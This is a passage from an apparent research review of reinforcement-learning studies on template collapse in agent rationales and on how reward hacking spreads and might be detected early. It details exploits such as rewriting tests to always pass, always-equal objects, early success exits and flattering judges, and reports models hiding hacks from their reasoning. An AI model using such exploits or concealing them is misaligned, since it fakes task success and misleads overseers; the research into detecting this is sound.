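Neither measure shows whether the reasoning is good. A model that copied the numbers from each problem into a stock sentence would score well, because the numbers would identify the prompt. A batch of nearly identical problems would give a low score even if the model reasoned carefully about each one.

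### Why might templates spread?

Wang and colleagues blame low reward variance, which weakens the reward's influence on the update. They prove that the size of the task gradient, the part of the update that comes from the reward, is at most a constant times the square root of the prompt's reward variance. Reducing the variance by a factor of 100 lowers this limit by a factor of 10.

The KL penalty and the entropy bonus don't depend on the reward, so they still contribute when the task gradient shrinks. If the task gradient has a size of 1 and these regularisation terms contribute 0.1, they make up 9% of the combined size. If the task gradient falls to 0.1, their share rises to 50%. Wang and colleagues argue that regularisation pushes the model in the same way on every problem, and gradually reduces the differences between rationales for different problems.

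To test the first part of this explanation, they sorted training prompts into six equal groups by reward variance and measured the gradients from each. The task gradient was larger in groups with higher variance, while the regularisation gradient was about the same in all six. Regularisation therefore has more relative influence on low-variance prompts. This doesn't show that regularisation creates templates, and two of their other results suggest that it may not.

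The KL penalty compares the policy with the reference model on the same prompt, so a reference model whose reasoning depends on the problem should pull the policy back toward doing the same. Wang and colleagues prove that a policy close enough to the reference on every prompt must have similar mutual information. In their training runs, estimates of mutual information fell sharply in the baseline run but held up in runs with KL or entropy regularisation. If regularisation made reasoning depend less on the problem, those runs should have lost mutual information too.

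Noise could also be responsible. The task gradient was still substantial on prompts whose reward variance was near zero, although it carried almost no useful information. GRPO makes this worse because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. In the researchers' version of Sokoban, each action lowers the reward by 0.1. Suppose 16 rollouts all fail, and 15 get the same reward while one scores 0.1 higher because it took one fewer action. That rollout gets an advantage of about +3.9, the same as if it had been the only one to solve the puzzle. Training then reinforces whatever its rationale happened to contain.

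Wei and colleagues explain the collapse in the card game differently. They argue that the reward depends only on the agent's actions, so nothing corrects its reasoning. They had a second model rewrite faulty thoughts at each step and trained the agent to imitate the corrections, which prevented the collapse and greatly improved its play. Having a model only score the thoughts didn't raise the success rate. But the correcting model could also run code that worked out valid formulas, so the experiment can't separate the effect of feedback on the agent's reasoning from the effect of help with the game.

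### Training on prompts with varied rewards

Experiments that changed reward variance provide stronger evidence for its role. In one, Wang and colleagues sorted each batch of Sokoban prompts into quarters by reward variance and trained four 3-billion-parameter models, each on only one quarter.

| Prompts used for training | Success | Mutual information score | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest variance | 21.1% | 0.95 | 2.02 |
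| Second quarter | 19.5% | 0.93 | 1.53 |
| Third quarter | 10.7% | 0.81 | 1.41 |
| Lowest variance | 11.0% | 0.73 | 1.87 |

Mutual information fell steadily from the top row to the bottom, while entropy followed no clear order. Success also declined, but not as steadily as Wang and colleagues describe, because the bottom two models were practically tied. Rewards barely varied in the bottom two quarters, so the tie isn't surprising. The experiment supports the claim that a model learns more, and keeps its reasoning closer to the problem, when its rollouts earn different rewards. It doesn't show that the loss of mutual information caused the lower success.

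A filter puts this idea into practice, building on the selection method in the original *RAGEN* study. For each batch, a program ranks the prompts by reward variance and keeps the smallest set that accounts for, say, 90% of the total. If eight prompts have variances of 5, 4, 0.5, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0, the first two account for 90%, so the filter drops the other six. In one Sokoban run, the filter kept an average of 3.2 prompts out of 8.

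With this filter, the 3-billion-parameter model's best success rate during training rose from 12.9% to 28.9% on Sokoban and from 67.0% to 77.9% on Frozen Lake. The filter made almost no difference on two mathematics tasks, where the model already scored above 90%. Average success across tasks improved for every algorithm and model in the main comparison, though some individual results got worse. The size of the benefit is uncertain, because in three separate comparisons on Sokoban the same model reached 24%, 29% and 38% with the filter, and 13%, 16% and 17% without it.

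The filter works only if differences in reward reflect what the agent did. Wang and colleagues made the ice in Frozen Lake increasingly slippery, so that chance decided more of the outcome. Filtering helped until about half the movement was random, but the advantage disappeared when 80% to 100% of it was. Filtering also helps little when all prompts have similar variance, since the program then discards useful data. This happened on Frozen Lake with GRPO, where filtering lowered success by 5 points.

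In another experiment, the researchers kept every prompt but trained on only half of the rollouts, those with the highest and lowest rewards. Compared with no filtering, this raised success from 12.9% to 16.8% but lowered the mutual information score from 0.83 to 0.20. The agent therefore improved for some reason other than a closer link between its reasoning and the puzzle.

### Does mutual information give an early warning?

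Wang and colleagues report that, without filtering, mutual information fell significantly before task success did. An early-warning system needs this kind of result, but they don't say how many training steps the lead lasted or how often mutual information fell without a later loss of performance.

Their accounts of entropy in these runs also differ. They describe it as stable in the abstract and conclusion but as elevated in the results, and in the caption to the chart of the runs they write that it "spikes". If entropy did spike, a developer could have seen that something was wrong without measuring mutual information, as with the erratic entropy in the original *RAGEN* study. Mutual information would still help explain the spike, since higher entropy could also mean that the model was exploring more.

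Wang and colleagues trained agents with different strengths of filtering, KL penalty and entropy bonus, then calculated each statistic's rank correlation with task success. The best of several mutual information estimates had a correlation of +0.39, while the entropy measures ranged from −0.11 to −0.14. Mutual information was the better guide, but it accounted for only about 15% of the variation in the runs' ranking, and choosing the best of several estimates tends to exaggerate a relationship.

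A separate set of Sokoban runs gave less encouraging results. Wang and colleagues tried 12 ways of selecting prompts and recorded retrieval accuracy when each run's success rate peaked. The table shows five of the 12 methods. A run counts as collapsed if its success rate fell below 1% at any point.

| Prompts kept for training | Peak success | Retrieval accuracy | Collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 17% | 54% | Yes |
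| Top prompts supplying 90% of reward variance | 38% | 84% | No |
| Half with the highest reward variance | 44% | 89% | No |
| Any with at least 20% of the highest variance in the batch | 45% | 36% | No |
| Selected by length of response | 16% | 91% | Yes |

Of the 12 runs, the most successful had the lowest retrieval accuracy and the least successful had the highest, so a developer who relied on this measure would have misjudged both. Across all 12, the rank correlation with peak success was about −0.16 for retrieval accuracy and about −0.05 for entropy, neither distinguishable from zero with so few runs. Average retrieval accuracy was also similar in the five runs that collapsed (67%) and the seven that didn't (70%).

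Reward variance may be a more useful warning sign than mutual information, and it takes much less computation. Its correlation with task reward was +0.63, though part of that is arithmetic, since rewards vary more as the success rate rises toward 50%. Wang and colleagues still relied on reward variance in their own runs, stopping training if it stayed below 10% of its early level for five iterations in a row or if success remained below 1%.

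These results come from small models, mostly with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, trained for at most 400 iterations. Larger models start with more ways of reasoning about a problem. The experiments can't show whether larger models would start relying on templates as readily, or whether mutual information would give more warning if they did.

### Shorter and more uniform rationales

Wang and colleagues also propose an easily measured sign that agents are settling into templates, which is that their rationales get shorter. They report that reasoning length fell in eight environments, including robot control, navigation and spatial puzzles, but only seven are distinct because the charts show Sokoban both with and without filtering. Rationales got shorter in the filtered Sokoban run too, although filtering is supposed to prevent template collapse. A fall in length therefore can't identify templates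 on its own, and rationales can also shorten because a model has become more efficient. One training method in *ReflectRL* (2026) produced responses of about 420 tokens, compared with more than 800 under GRPO, and was more accurate.

A uniform layout also doesn't reliably show that reasoning ignores the problem. *$R^3$* (2026) compared a robot-control model's reasoning on the same 30 scenes at three stages of training. The original model reasoned inventively but sometimes mentioned objects that weren't there. An intermediate round of training gave it a rigid format and removed most of those errors. Reinforcement learning then kept the format but made the reasoning more deliberate and more closely tied to the state of the scene. Thirty scenes from one project are a small sample, but they show that reinforcement learning can keep a fixed template without making the reasoning less dependent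 on the input.

An automatic format check wouldn't show whether the reasoning responds to the problem. Wang and colleagues found runs in which nearly every response had the required structure but the mutual information between the reasoning and the problem was low. A useful check would compare the details of the rationale with those of the problem, which retrieval accuracy does only roughly.

Some tasks may also need only one procedure. An agent that has learned a reliable way to cross a slippery grid might describe it in much the same words every time, but still choose moves that suit the particular grid because it can look back at the prompt. This could explain how the best Sokoban agent combined a 45% success rate with such low retrieval accuracy, though the researchers didn't test this. Similarly, an exploit such as skipping every test works on any coding problem, so its spread might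 lower mutual information while the reward rises. The experiments didn't examine reward hacking, so it is unknown whether mutual information would fall early enough to be a useful sign of it.

Generic rationales are a problem even when the agent performs well. If the text would be the same for any puzzle, a reader can't use it to tell why the agent chose a particular move, or to notice that it has started choosing moves for a different reason.

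## Why does reward hacking often spread suddenly?

In the OpenAI training run from the first section, hacking rose sharply each time the model found a hack that worked in nearly every environment. But an exploit can also spread at a steady rate from the start of training and still seem to appear suddenly, so a sharp rise doesn't always mean that something changed at that moment.

### Steady growth that looks like a jump

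Suppose a policy can either use an exploit or make an honest attempt. Each training step multiplies the probability of each option by e^(η × reward), where η is the learning rate, then rescales the two probabilities to add up to one. If the exploit earns Δ more reward than an honest attempt, each step multiplies the ratio of exploits to honest attempts by e^(ηΔ). The logarithm of that ratio is called the log-odds. If q is the exploit's share of rollouts, then

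log(q / (1 − q)) = starting log-odds + ηΔ × number of steps

For example, an exploit that always earns a reward of 1 has an advantage of 0.5 over honest attempts that succeed half the time. With η = 0.1, the log-odds of the exploit rise by 0.05 per step. The table starts with this exploit in 0.1% of rollouts.

| Share of rollouts | Log-odds | Steps, constant rise | Steps, plain softmax gradient |
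|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | −6.9 | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | −4.6 | 46 | 4,520 |
| 10% | −2.2 | 94 | 5,000 |
| 50% | 0 | 138 | 5,060 |
| 90% | 2.2 | 182 | 5,130 |

If the log-odds of reward hacking rise at a constant rate, the share of outputs that reward hack grows by only 0.005 percentage points in the first step but by 1.25 points per step when it is near 50%. A chart of the share would therefore look flat for about 50 steps and then rise steeply, even though the log-odds rise in a straight line.

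Developers who read samples can also easily miss the early growth. A developer who reads 20 random rollouts has a 2% chance of finding the exploit when it appears in 0.1% of rollouts, an 18% chance at 1% and an 88% chance at 10%.

The last column of the table uses a different update rule. A softmax policy gives each option a score and makes its probability proportional to e^score. Plain policy gradient training changes each score in proportion to the option's current probability, so the score of a rare option hardly moves. With two options, the log-odds rise by 2ηΔq(1 − q) per step. The table sets the learning rate so that this increase is 0.05 when the exploit's share is 50%. At 0.1%, the log-odds rise 250 times more slowly. The exploit takes about 4,500 steps to go from 0.1% to 1%, but only about 130 to go from 10% to 90%.

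GRPO partly offsets this, because a lone success in a group of 16 rollouts gets nearly four times the advantage that each success gets when half the group succeeds. But when 0.1% of rollouts use the exploit, only 1.6% of groups that size contain it.

Both columns are simplified illustrations. A real policy has many possible exploits, and what it learns on one problem affects the others. The reward advantage can also change as the model improves, and a KL penalty can stop the growth early. The formula for the optimal policy in the first section limits the total rise in log-odds to at most Δ/β. With an advantage of 0.5, an exploit that starts at 0.1% levels off at about 13% if β = 0.1 and at 96% if β = 0.05.

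### Does an exploit have to grow?

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derive the growth rate for a neural network whose weights affect every response at once. Their verifier gives a reward of 1 to correct solutions and hacks alike, and 0 to everything else. Hacks therefore have an advantage over failures but none over correct solutions. The log-odds of a hack relative to a correct solution change at the rate

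p(1 − p) × (leakage + q × D)

where p is the share of responses that the verifier accepts, q is the share of accepted responses that are hacks, and D measures how differently the weights would have to change to favour hacks and to favour correct solutions. The term q × D is never negative, and it grows as hacks become more common, so hacking can reinforce itself. While hacks are rare, this term is small and leakage largely determines what happens.

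Leakage is positive when the same changes that favour correct solutions over failures also favour hacks over correct solutions. A habit of reading the test files could have this effect. Leakage can also be negative, and hacks may then become rarer relative to correct solutions. In a simulation, correctness improved along with the reward when hacks began as 10% of accepted responses. It improved and then declined when they began as 30%, and declined throughout when they began as 50%.

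Experiments with language models show the same range of outcomes. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) comes closest to testing a fixed reward advantage. It trained an 8-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning and added a bonus to the reward whenever a response contained the word "absolutely". Models that reasoned before answering exploited the bonus sooner than models that didn't, but within 100 steps both kinds were using the word almost as often as possible.

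Exploits that take more effort don't always spread. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gave models arithmetic puzzles as two files, one for the solution and one for the test. A model could solve the puzzle, change its numbers or rewrite the test. Of eight models trained directly with reinforcement learning, only two learned to hack.

The researchers then fine-tuned the other models on about 15,600 worked examples from a stronger model, 1.2% of which happened to contain hacks. The hacking rate still started near zero, but several of the models began hacking within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and two of them reached peak rates of 80% to 90%. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model never adopted the hack, and two smaller models stayed below 20%.

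In another test with three small models, the researchers kept the number of examples at 2,000 and varied the proportion of hacks. Hacking began later when 5% of the examples were hacks than when 10% or 20% were. The simple growth model predicts such a delay: with a rise of 0.05 per step, halving the starting odds delays every later milestone by about 14 steps.

In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, Qwen models learned to hack "very slowly" on about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit, unless the prompt asked them to look for hacks. EleutherAI suspects that the Qwen 3 models don't readily transfer a tendency to hack from one coding problem to another. An exploit that the model has to rediscover on every problem would spread much more slowly than one it can reuse.

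### When hacking retreats before it spreads

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, found that attempts to hack the reward rose, fell and rose again, which a fixed advantage can't produce. They trained two small models on medium and hard programming problems and let them rewrite the function that tested their code. In the first 10 steps, the models tried this in many rollouts, but most attempts failed because the new tests still contained checks that the model's own solution couldn't pass. Over roughly the next 15 steps, the models went back to honest attempts, which rarely succeeded. The models then started rewriting the tests again, this time with print statements that always passed, and this hack became dominant. The pattern appeared with five different random seeds for each model.

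The early hacks had no reward advantage, so training suppressed them. The print-statement version did have an advantage, which depended on how often honest attempts succeeded. On easier problems, one of the two models kept solving them honestly and never returned to hacking. Wu and Tang also limited how many correct rollouts could contribute to each update, and successful hacking took over sooner when the limit was lower. Khalifa and colleagues also saw some models start hacking once their true performance had stopped improving.

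Hacking attempts can therefore decline just before hacking spreads, so a developer who saw fewer of them after step 10 might wrongly conclude that the problem had gone away. A developer who counted the two ways of rewriting the tests separately could have seen one spreading while the total was falling.

### A bias planted in the judge

To study the timing of hacking, researchers need to know what the exploit is and when it takes hold. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026; not the *RAGEN* team) introduces an environment called CHERRL for this purpose. A judge model scores each response against a list of criteria, and this "clean" score is the gold reward. A second judge looks for one planted feature and adds a 0.5 bonus if it finds it. The proxy reward is the clean score plus any bonus.

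The planted features were favoured words, a warm closing tone, self-praise and a rigid three-part format. The researchers used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, in eight runs, one for each combination of feature and dataset. The two datasets were VerInstruct, which tests instruction following, and HealthBench, which contains medical questions.

Onset is the first step at which two smoothed measures both exceed their thresholds. One is the average gap between the proxy reward and the clean reward, and the other is how common the planted feature is among the highest-scoring responses. Wang and colleagues tried 12 pairs of thresholds and used the step that came up most often. The table also shows the earliest and latest results and an odds ratio for each run. An odds ratio above 1 means that, in the first 60 steps, the feature was more common in successful responses than in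 unsuccessful ones.

| Dataset | Planted bias | Onset (step) | Range | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Tone | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Favoured words | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct | Favoured words | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |

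In every run except the format run, use of the planted feature rose by at least 40% in the 100 steps after onset. The other two settings, tone on VerInstruct and format on HealthBench, produced no hacking. Wang and colleagues suggest that these features were too rare in those kinds of response for the model to find them in time, but they didn't test this with longer runs.

Hacking is already well established at onset under this definition. The lowest threshold for the reward gap is 0.08 and the bonus is 0.5, so at least 16% of responses must already earn the bonus. In the simple growth model, an exploit that starts at 0.1% of responses reaches 20% at step 110, when its log-odds have risen 80% of the way to their value at 50%.

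Hacking didn't always cancel out the gains from training. On HealthBench, the untrained model scored 42.8 and a model trained without any planted bias scored 47.4. The model that exploited favoured words still scored 44.4, while the one that learned to praise itself fell to 36.1.

### Discoverability and exploitability

Wang and colleagues distinguish a bias's discoverability from its exploitability. Discoverability is how soon a model finds the bias, measured by the step at which hacking begins. Exploitability is the rate at which hacking grows after that.

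They argue that a model discovers a bias more easily if the planted feature tends to appear in good responses, since training then reinforces the two together. The table fits this fairly well. The rank correlation between odds ratio and onset is −0.83, though across only six runs. Self-praise was less common in successful responses and took more than 450 steps to take hold.

Their figures don't support their claim that the relationship also held when they changed the size of the bonus. They repeated two of the settings with bonuses of 0.3 and 1. With both bonuses, favoured words on HealthBench had a lower odds ratio than format on VerInstruct, yet hacking began much earlier (step 133 compared with 316, and step 70 compared with 262). How often the feature appears at the start of training may matter more, and the odds ratio doesn't measure that.

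In discussing exploitability, Wang and colleagues emphasise how easily the model can produce the feature. When they asked Qwen3-4B for each feature directly, it satisfied the judge 100% of the time for favoured words, 99% for tone and 95% for self-praise, but only 66% for format. This could explain why the format hack spread slowly, although it is only one run.

The measurements allow a rough check of the growth model. On HealthBench, favoured words appeared in 20% of responses at step 93, 40% at step 103 and 60% at step 111. The log-odds rose at a nearly constant rate of about 0.10 per step. At that rate, going from 0.1% to 20% would take only 55 steps, but the words took 93 steps to reach 20%, so they must have started below 0.1% or spread more slowly at first. The format hack took 140 steps to go from 20% to 30%, and its log-odds rose by only about 0.004 per step.

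The size of the bonus had less effect than the simple model predicts. Doubling it from 0.5 to 1 should have doubled the growth rate, but favoured words spread at about 0.09 per step. This may be because GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group, which largely cancels the size of the bonus once the bonus accounts for most of the variation.

Hacking may spread less abruptly outside the laboratory than it does in CHERRL. CHERRL's bonus is all or nothing, while a real judge might give slightly higher scores to slightly longer answers, a preference that a model could exploit gradually.

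### Predicting onset before training

Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) found in *SimHack* that measuring how often a model hacks before training isn't enough to predict onset, although the growth model suggests it could be. They collected 325 runs of Qwen3 models with 0.6 or 4 billion parameters on programming problems, using 33 training recipes, each a combination of starting model, problem order and settings such as the learning rate. They defined onset as the first step at which at least half of the rollouts hacked. Some models that hacked more often at the start reached onset later, and the same starting model reached it at very different times under different recipes.

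SimHack is a simulator that tracks the probability of a correct solution, a hack or some other outcome on each training problem. At every step, it samples outcomes from these probabilities, then adjusts the log-odds of each kind of outcome across all the problems. The simple growth model is a special case with one problem, two kinds of outcome and the same adjustment at every step. In the full simulator, a hack on one problem can make hacks on other problems more likely, and the growth of hacking can speed up or slow down.

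The researchers fitted the simulator to 10 runs of the smaller model under one recipe, then used it to predict when hacking would take over in the larger model under eight recipes. The table compares the simulator's predictions with estimates from five real runs of each of the eight recipes.

| Basis for the prediction | Average error in median onset | Rank correlation across recipes |
|---|---|---|
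| SimHack | 11.3% | 0.85 |
| Five real runs of the target recipe | 23.5% | 0.67 |

A simulator can beat real runs here because onset varies so much by chance that the median of five runs is a noisy estimate. The average error looks slightly better than it should because it includes the recipe with the lowest learning rate, where both methods had zero error. That is probably because hacking never took over and every run was assigned the final step as its onset. Without that recipe, SimHack's average error is 12.9%.

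Onset tended to come earlier with more rollouts per problem, as expected for a rare hack. If 0.1% of rollouts contain the hack, a group of 64 has a 6.2% chance of including at least one of them, compared with 1.6% for a group of 16. Hacking also took over relatively early when training began with the easiest problems. Deng and colleagues suggest that correct solutions compete less with hacks later in such a run because they become scarce when only hard problems remain. Their explanation is consistent with Wu and Tang's experiments. Deng and colleagues also used the simulator to choose four other problem orderings. In real training, onset came 96.6% later on average with these than with four standard orderings.

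The main limitation for an early-warning system is that the models answered without writing out their reasoning first. The simulator also needs labels that show which rollouts are hacks, so it can estimate when a known kind of hack will take over but can't reveal an unknown one.

CHERRL and SimHack also define onset differently. In the simple growth model, hacking reaches CHERRL's threshold of about 20% at step 110 and SimHack's threshold of 50% at step 138. A warning sign at step 90 would therefore come 20 steps before onset by CHERRL's definition and 48 steps before it by SimHack's.

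### Gradual decline and phase transitions

Early research on learned reward models described a more gradual failure. In 2022, Gao and colleagues fitted the curve d(a − b log d) to the gold score, where d is the distance from the starting policy. The curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and returns to its starting level at d = e^(a/b), about 2.7 times as far out. It is nearly flat around the peak, so no single step marks the start of the decline. In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues attribute such declines to strong optimisation, which pushes a policy toward unusual outputs that the evaluator's training data barely covered. The policy can then exploit many small scoring errors without finding one decisive trick.

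Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt reported sharper changes in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), which compared reinforcement learning agents of different capability. They described "phase transitions", thresholds of capability at which an agent's behaviour changed qualitatively and its true reward fell sharply. The surges in CHERRL, by contrast, occur within a single training run. Steady growth in log-odds can produce such a surge without a capability threshold, but a run can also involve both. If a model becomes able to carry out an exploit partway through training, as Wu and Tang's models did, the exploit gains its advantage at that point and then spreads.

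### What a sudden shift in rationales implies

If a new kind of reasoning suddenly becomes common, training may have been reinforcing it for many steps. The cause may therefore predate the jump by a long way, and developers can check older rollouts for it. If the log-odds of the new pattern rose in a straight line, steady reinforcement is a likely explanation. A sharp bend suggests something changed, such as the training data, the scoring or the model's ability to make the pattern work.

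A useful technique would spread as suddenly as a hack if it started out equally common and had the same reward advantage, so a sudden shift doesn't show that the model is hacking. For example, the rapid change of style that Zhao and colleagues observed came with a large gain in accuracy.

Moya and colleagues prove a more general limit. They compare a case in which every accepted response is correct with one in which some are hacks, keeping the verifier and the training process the same. The prompts, responses, rewards and gradients have the same distribution in both cases, so no monitor can tell the cases apart from that record alone. The proof assumes that the monitor has no information about correctness beyond the verifier's scores. Someone who understands the task may be able to spot a plan to skip the tests in a rationale.

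Even a little extra information about correctness can make a large difference. Moya and colleagues trained a small model to replace digits in a sequence, using a verifier that checked only the last two. With ordinary GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers on test problems, but only 2.2% of the answers were correct. When the researchers checked a quarter of the accepted responses and used the results to correct the training, 95.2% of the answers were correct.

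The absence of a sudden shift doesn't rule out reward hacking. CHERRL's format hack spread slowly, and a policy can over-optimise a learned reward model gradually.

A developer who already knows which pattern to count could get some warning of a surge by tracking the pattern's log-odds. In the simple model, the exploit's share is 1% at step 46 and 2% at step 60. Extending a straight line through the log-odds at those two points correctly predicts that the share will reach 50% at step 138. But samples of 1,000 rollouts would be expected to contain only about 10 exploits at step 46 and 20 at step 60. The log-odds rise by 0.70 between them, with a 95% margin of error of about 0.76, so a doubling in the count could be due to chance.

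## Does the reasoning change before hacking becomes common?

Counting exploits gives developers little warning while exploits are rare. A model's written reasoning could help if the model starts discussing the tests and their weaknesses well before it cheats often. Two recent experiments examined whether this happens, and their results appear to conflict. In one, a model could explain how hacks worked about 60 training steps before hacking became common. In the other, most of the earliest exploits followed reasoning that never mentioned exploiting anything.

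### Asking a model about hacked solutions

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained the coding model Qwen2.5-Coder-14B on 3,200 competition programming problems using GRPO. The proxy reward was the fraction of tests the code passed in an incomplete test suite with three loopholes. The code could return an object that counts as equal to anything, stop the program with a success signal before any test failed, or add a configuration file that turned failures into passes. The gold reward came from a complete test suite. A solution counted as a hack if it scored at least 0.8 on the proxy and below 0.1 on the complete suite.

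PRIME, short for the paper's title, is the ability to judge whether a solution is correct, predict whether the evaluator will accept it, and work out how a wrong solution could pass. To measure it, Beigi and colleagues gave every checkpoint the same problems and solutions and asked a question about each of these three parts. Two judge models scored the answers from 0 to 5. In an audit of 600 examples, the judges agreed with each other on 94% of the labels and with human annotators on 92%.

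| Ability | Question, in brief | Step at which the score passed its threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Judging correctness | Does this solution solve the task? | 27 |
| Predicting acceptance | Would a limited evaluator accept it? | 47 |
| Reasoning about exploits | Is there a way it could pass despite failing the task? | 103 |

Sustained hacking, which means at least 25% of rollouts in two consecutive checks, began near step 164.

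The judges' score for judging correctness rewarded clear verdicts with specific reasons, whether or not the verdicts were right. The score's early rise at step 27 therefore shows that the model had begun to give clear verdicts, but most of its verdicts on hacks were wrong. At step 40, after the score had passed its threshold, the model's reasoning still treated 82% of a fixed set of hacked solutions as correct and acknowledged 11% as incorrect. By step 200, it treated 14% as correct and acknowledged 74% as incorrect. At both steps, it was uncertain about the rest.

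One example in the paper follows the model's reasoning about the always-equal object. At step 40, the model wrote that the object would guarantee a match with the expected answer, and treated this as a solution. At step 80, it expressed uncertainty about whether the trick counted. At step 140, it wrote that the object didn't solve the problem but that the tests would accept it. The exploit appeared more than 60 steps before the model's answers about exploits passed their threshold, so someone reading the rationale at step 40 would have found a mistaken claim of success but no plan to cheat.

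The 60-step lead is also measured only against outright hacking. The pass rate on the complete test suite peaked at 49% near step 100 and then fell to 12%, while the proxy pass rate climbed to 86%. As the two rates diverged, the model produced more solutions that satisfied the proxy but passed only some of the complete tests. A developer who ran the complete suite on a sample of rollouts might have noticed a problem soon after step 100 without asking the model anything. The questions would be most useful where no such suite exists.

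### Forecasting the hacking rate

Beigi and colleagues combined the three scores into one number, the share of hacked solutions for which all three answers scored at least 4. This share passed 0.35 near step 124, about 40 steps before sustained hacking began. They chose that threshold to describe the curves, but report that nearby thresholds give the same order of events.

The combined score and the hacking rate both rise during training, so the score might add no information beyond the hacking rate. To test this, 200 checkpoints from before onset were grouped by both measures. The table shows the average hacking rate 20 steps later for each group.

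| Current hacking rate | Low score | Medium score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | 5% | 18% | 37% |
| 5–15% | 12% | 31% | 56% |
| 15–30% | 25% | 48% | 63% |

Checkpoints that hacked in fewer than 5% of rollouts but had a high score reached a 37% hacking rate within 20 steps, compared with 25% for checkpoints that already hacked in 15–30% of rollouts but had a low score.

The bands are wide, however. Rates of 0.1% and 4.9% both count as under 5%, but if the log-odds of hacking rise by 0.12 per step, the first rate reaches about 1% after 20 steps and the second reaches about 36%. A high score may therefore partly identify checkpoints where hacking was already close to 5%. A stricter test would compare the score with a forecast based on the exact hacking rate and its recent trend.

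A later experiment provides better evidence. At step 180, when about 40% of rollouts were hacks, the researchers copied the model and continued training the copies with different rewards. In each of three copies, they closed two loopholes and left one open. Hacking shifted to whichever loophole remained, and the model's ability to explain that exploit rose 12 to 17 steps before its use of it did. This lead is harder to attribute to a general rise in hacking, though the model had already learned to hack by then.

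When another copy was trained with the gold reward, its hacking rate fell from 40% to 3%, but its combined score stayed at about 0.73. After 80 steps, the researchers restored the original reward, and hacking returned to 25% within 22 steps. A high score thus indicates that a model will readily hack if hacking is rewarded. An alarm based on the score would have sounded throughout the 80 steps of gold-reward training, when the model hardly hacked.

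With random rewards, the score fell from 0.74 toward its original level of about 0.15 over 70 steps, so more training alone doesn't keep it high.

The score also rose with model size among the Qwen models. The 1.5-billion-parameter model ended training with a score of 0.10 and a hacking rate of 8%. The 7-billion-parameter version reached 0.62 and 48%, and the 14-billion-parameter version reached 0.78 and 65%. But an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had the highest score in this comparison, 0.82, and hacked in only 48% of rollouts. A threshold that suits one model may therefore be wrong for another.

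### How much of this reached the rationales?

All of these lead times come from asking the model direct questions, which it never faced during training. The question about exploits also suggests that a solution might pass without solving the task, so it could prompt ideas that the model would not otherwise have written down.

Beigi and colleagues also had the judges score the rationales from training for the same three abilities. Throughout training, the rationales showed less of the combined ability than the answers did, and the gap was largest for reasoning about exploits. About a third (32.7%) of the exploit recognition in the answers was absent from the rationales. The share can be much larger in other models. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) used the same three loopholes in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* and found that the reasoning hid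 or disguised about 30% of hacks in two Qwen models, but nearly all of them in a Llama and a Gemma model.

A developer who tracks only rationales can therefore expect a weaker signal than the direct questions give, and perhaps a later one. The developer can put those questions to each checkpoint without changing the training run. But this requires a collection of hacked solutions to ask about, which can include only exploits that someone has already thought of.

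### Exploits that looked accidental

EleutherAI started with successful exploits and looked back at the reasoning that led to them. Its earlier reinforcement learning runs had produced too little hacking to study, so the group tried supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate worked examples. After fine-tuning on 13 kinds of exploit, models from OpenAI's open GPT-OSS family used kinds they hadn't been trained on in about 25% of cases, without being asked. The rate for Qwen 3 was below 5%.

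EleutherAI next fine-tuned the 20-billion-parameter GPT-OSS model on 14 kinds of exploit and tested it on ten others. Each problem had a flawed checker, a secure checker and a hint about the flaw, such as a misleading note on how the evaluation worked. The exploit rate rose from about 0.03% at the first checkpoint to 61% at the last one measured.

The researchers then searched the rationales behind successful exploits for words such as "exploit", "cheat" and "bypass".

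| Checkpoint | Exploits examined | Rationales with no exploit words | Median position of the first exploit word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 75% | 99% of the way through |
| 15 | 56 | 62.5% | 74% |
| 44 | 192 | 16.7% | 41% |

Four exploits are too few to show much. The change between the later checkpoints is more convincing, since 35 of 56 rationales had no exploit words at checkpoint 15, compared with 32 of 192 at checkpoint 44. EleutherAI says the early exploits looked "accidental", because ordinary reasoning happened to end in code that the flawed checker accepted. Later exploits looked deliberate, though even at checkpoint 44 the first exploit word typically appeared 41% of the way through the rationale.

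The overall exploit rate rose from 0.45% at checkpoint 15 to 6.6% at checkpoint 44. If the rationales in the table are typical, exploits whose rationales used exploit words grew roughly 33-fold, from about 0.17% to 5.5% of attempts. Exploits without those words grew only about fourfold, from 0.28% to 1.1%. Searching for these words would have missed most of the first exploits, but their use was spreading well before exploits made up a large share of attempts.

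A developer could still have trouble seeing that growth. At checkpoint 15, a sample of 1,000 rollouts would contain about two successful exploits with such words. Failed attempts might add to the signal, since a rationale can describe an exploit that doesn't work. Harmless uses of the words would add noise. For example, a model might write that it will "exploit" the fact that a list is already sorted, or "bypass" an unnecessary calculation.

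### Starting the model's reasoning toward an exploit

EleutherAI also tried to estimate how likely a model was to produce an exploit before any appeared in ordinary samples. It used importance sampling, starting the model's rationale with words that tend to lead to an exploit, letting the model continue, and then correcting for how unlikely the model was to write those words itself.

The opening words came from a "donor", a copy of the model fine-tuned to respond to problems with exploits without reasoning first. When the donor then wrote out its reasoning before answering, it still produced a working exploit in about 34% of cases, and the reasoning usually showed that it intended to. The researchers gave the first few words of this reasoning to the model under study, a method they call reasoning interpolation.

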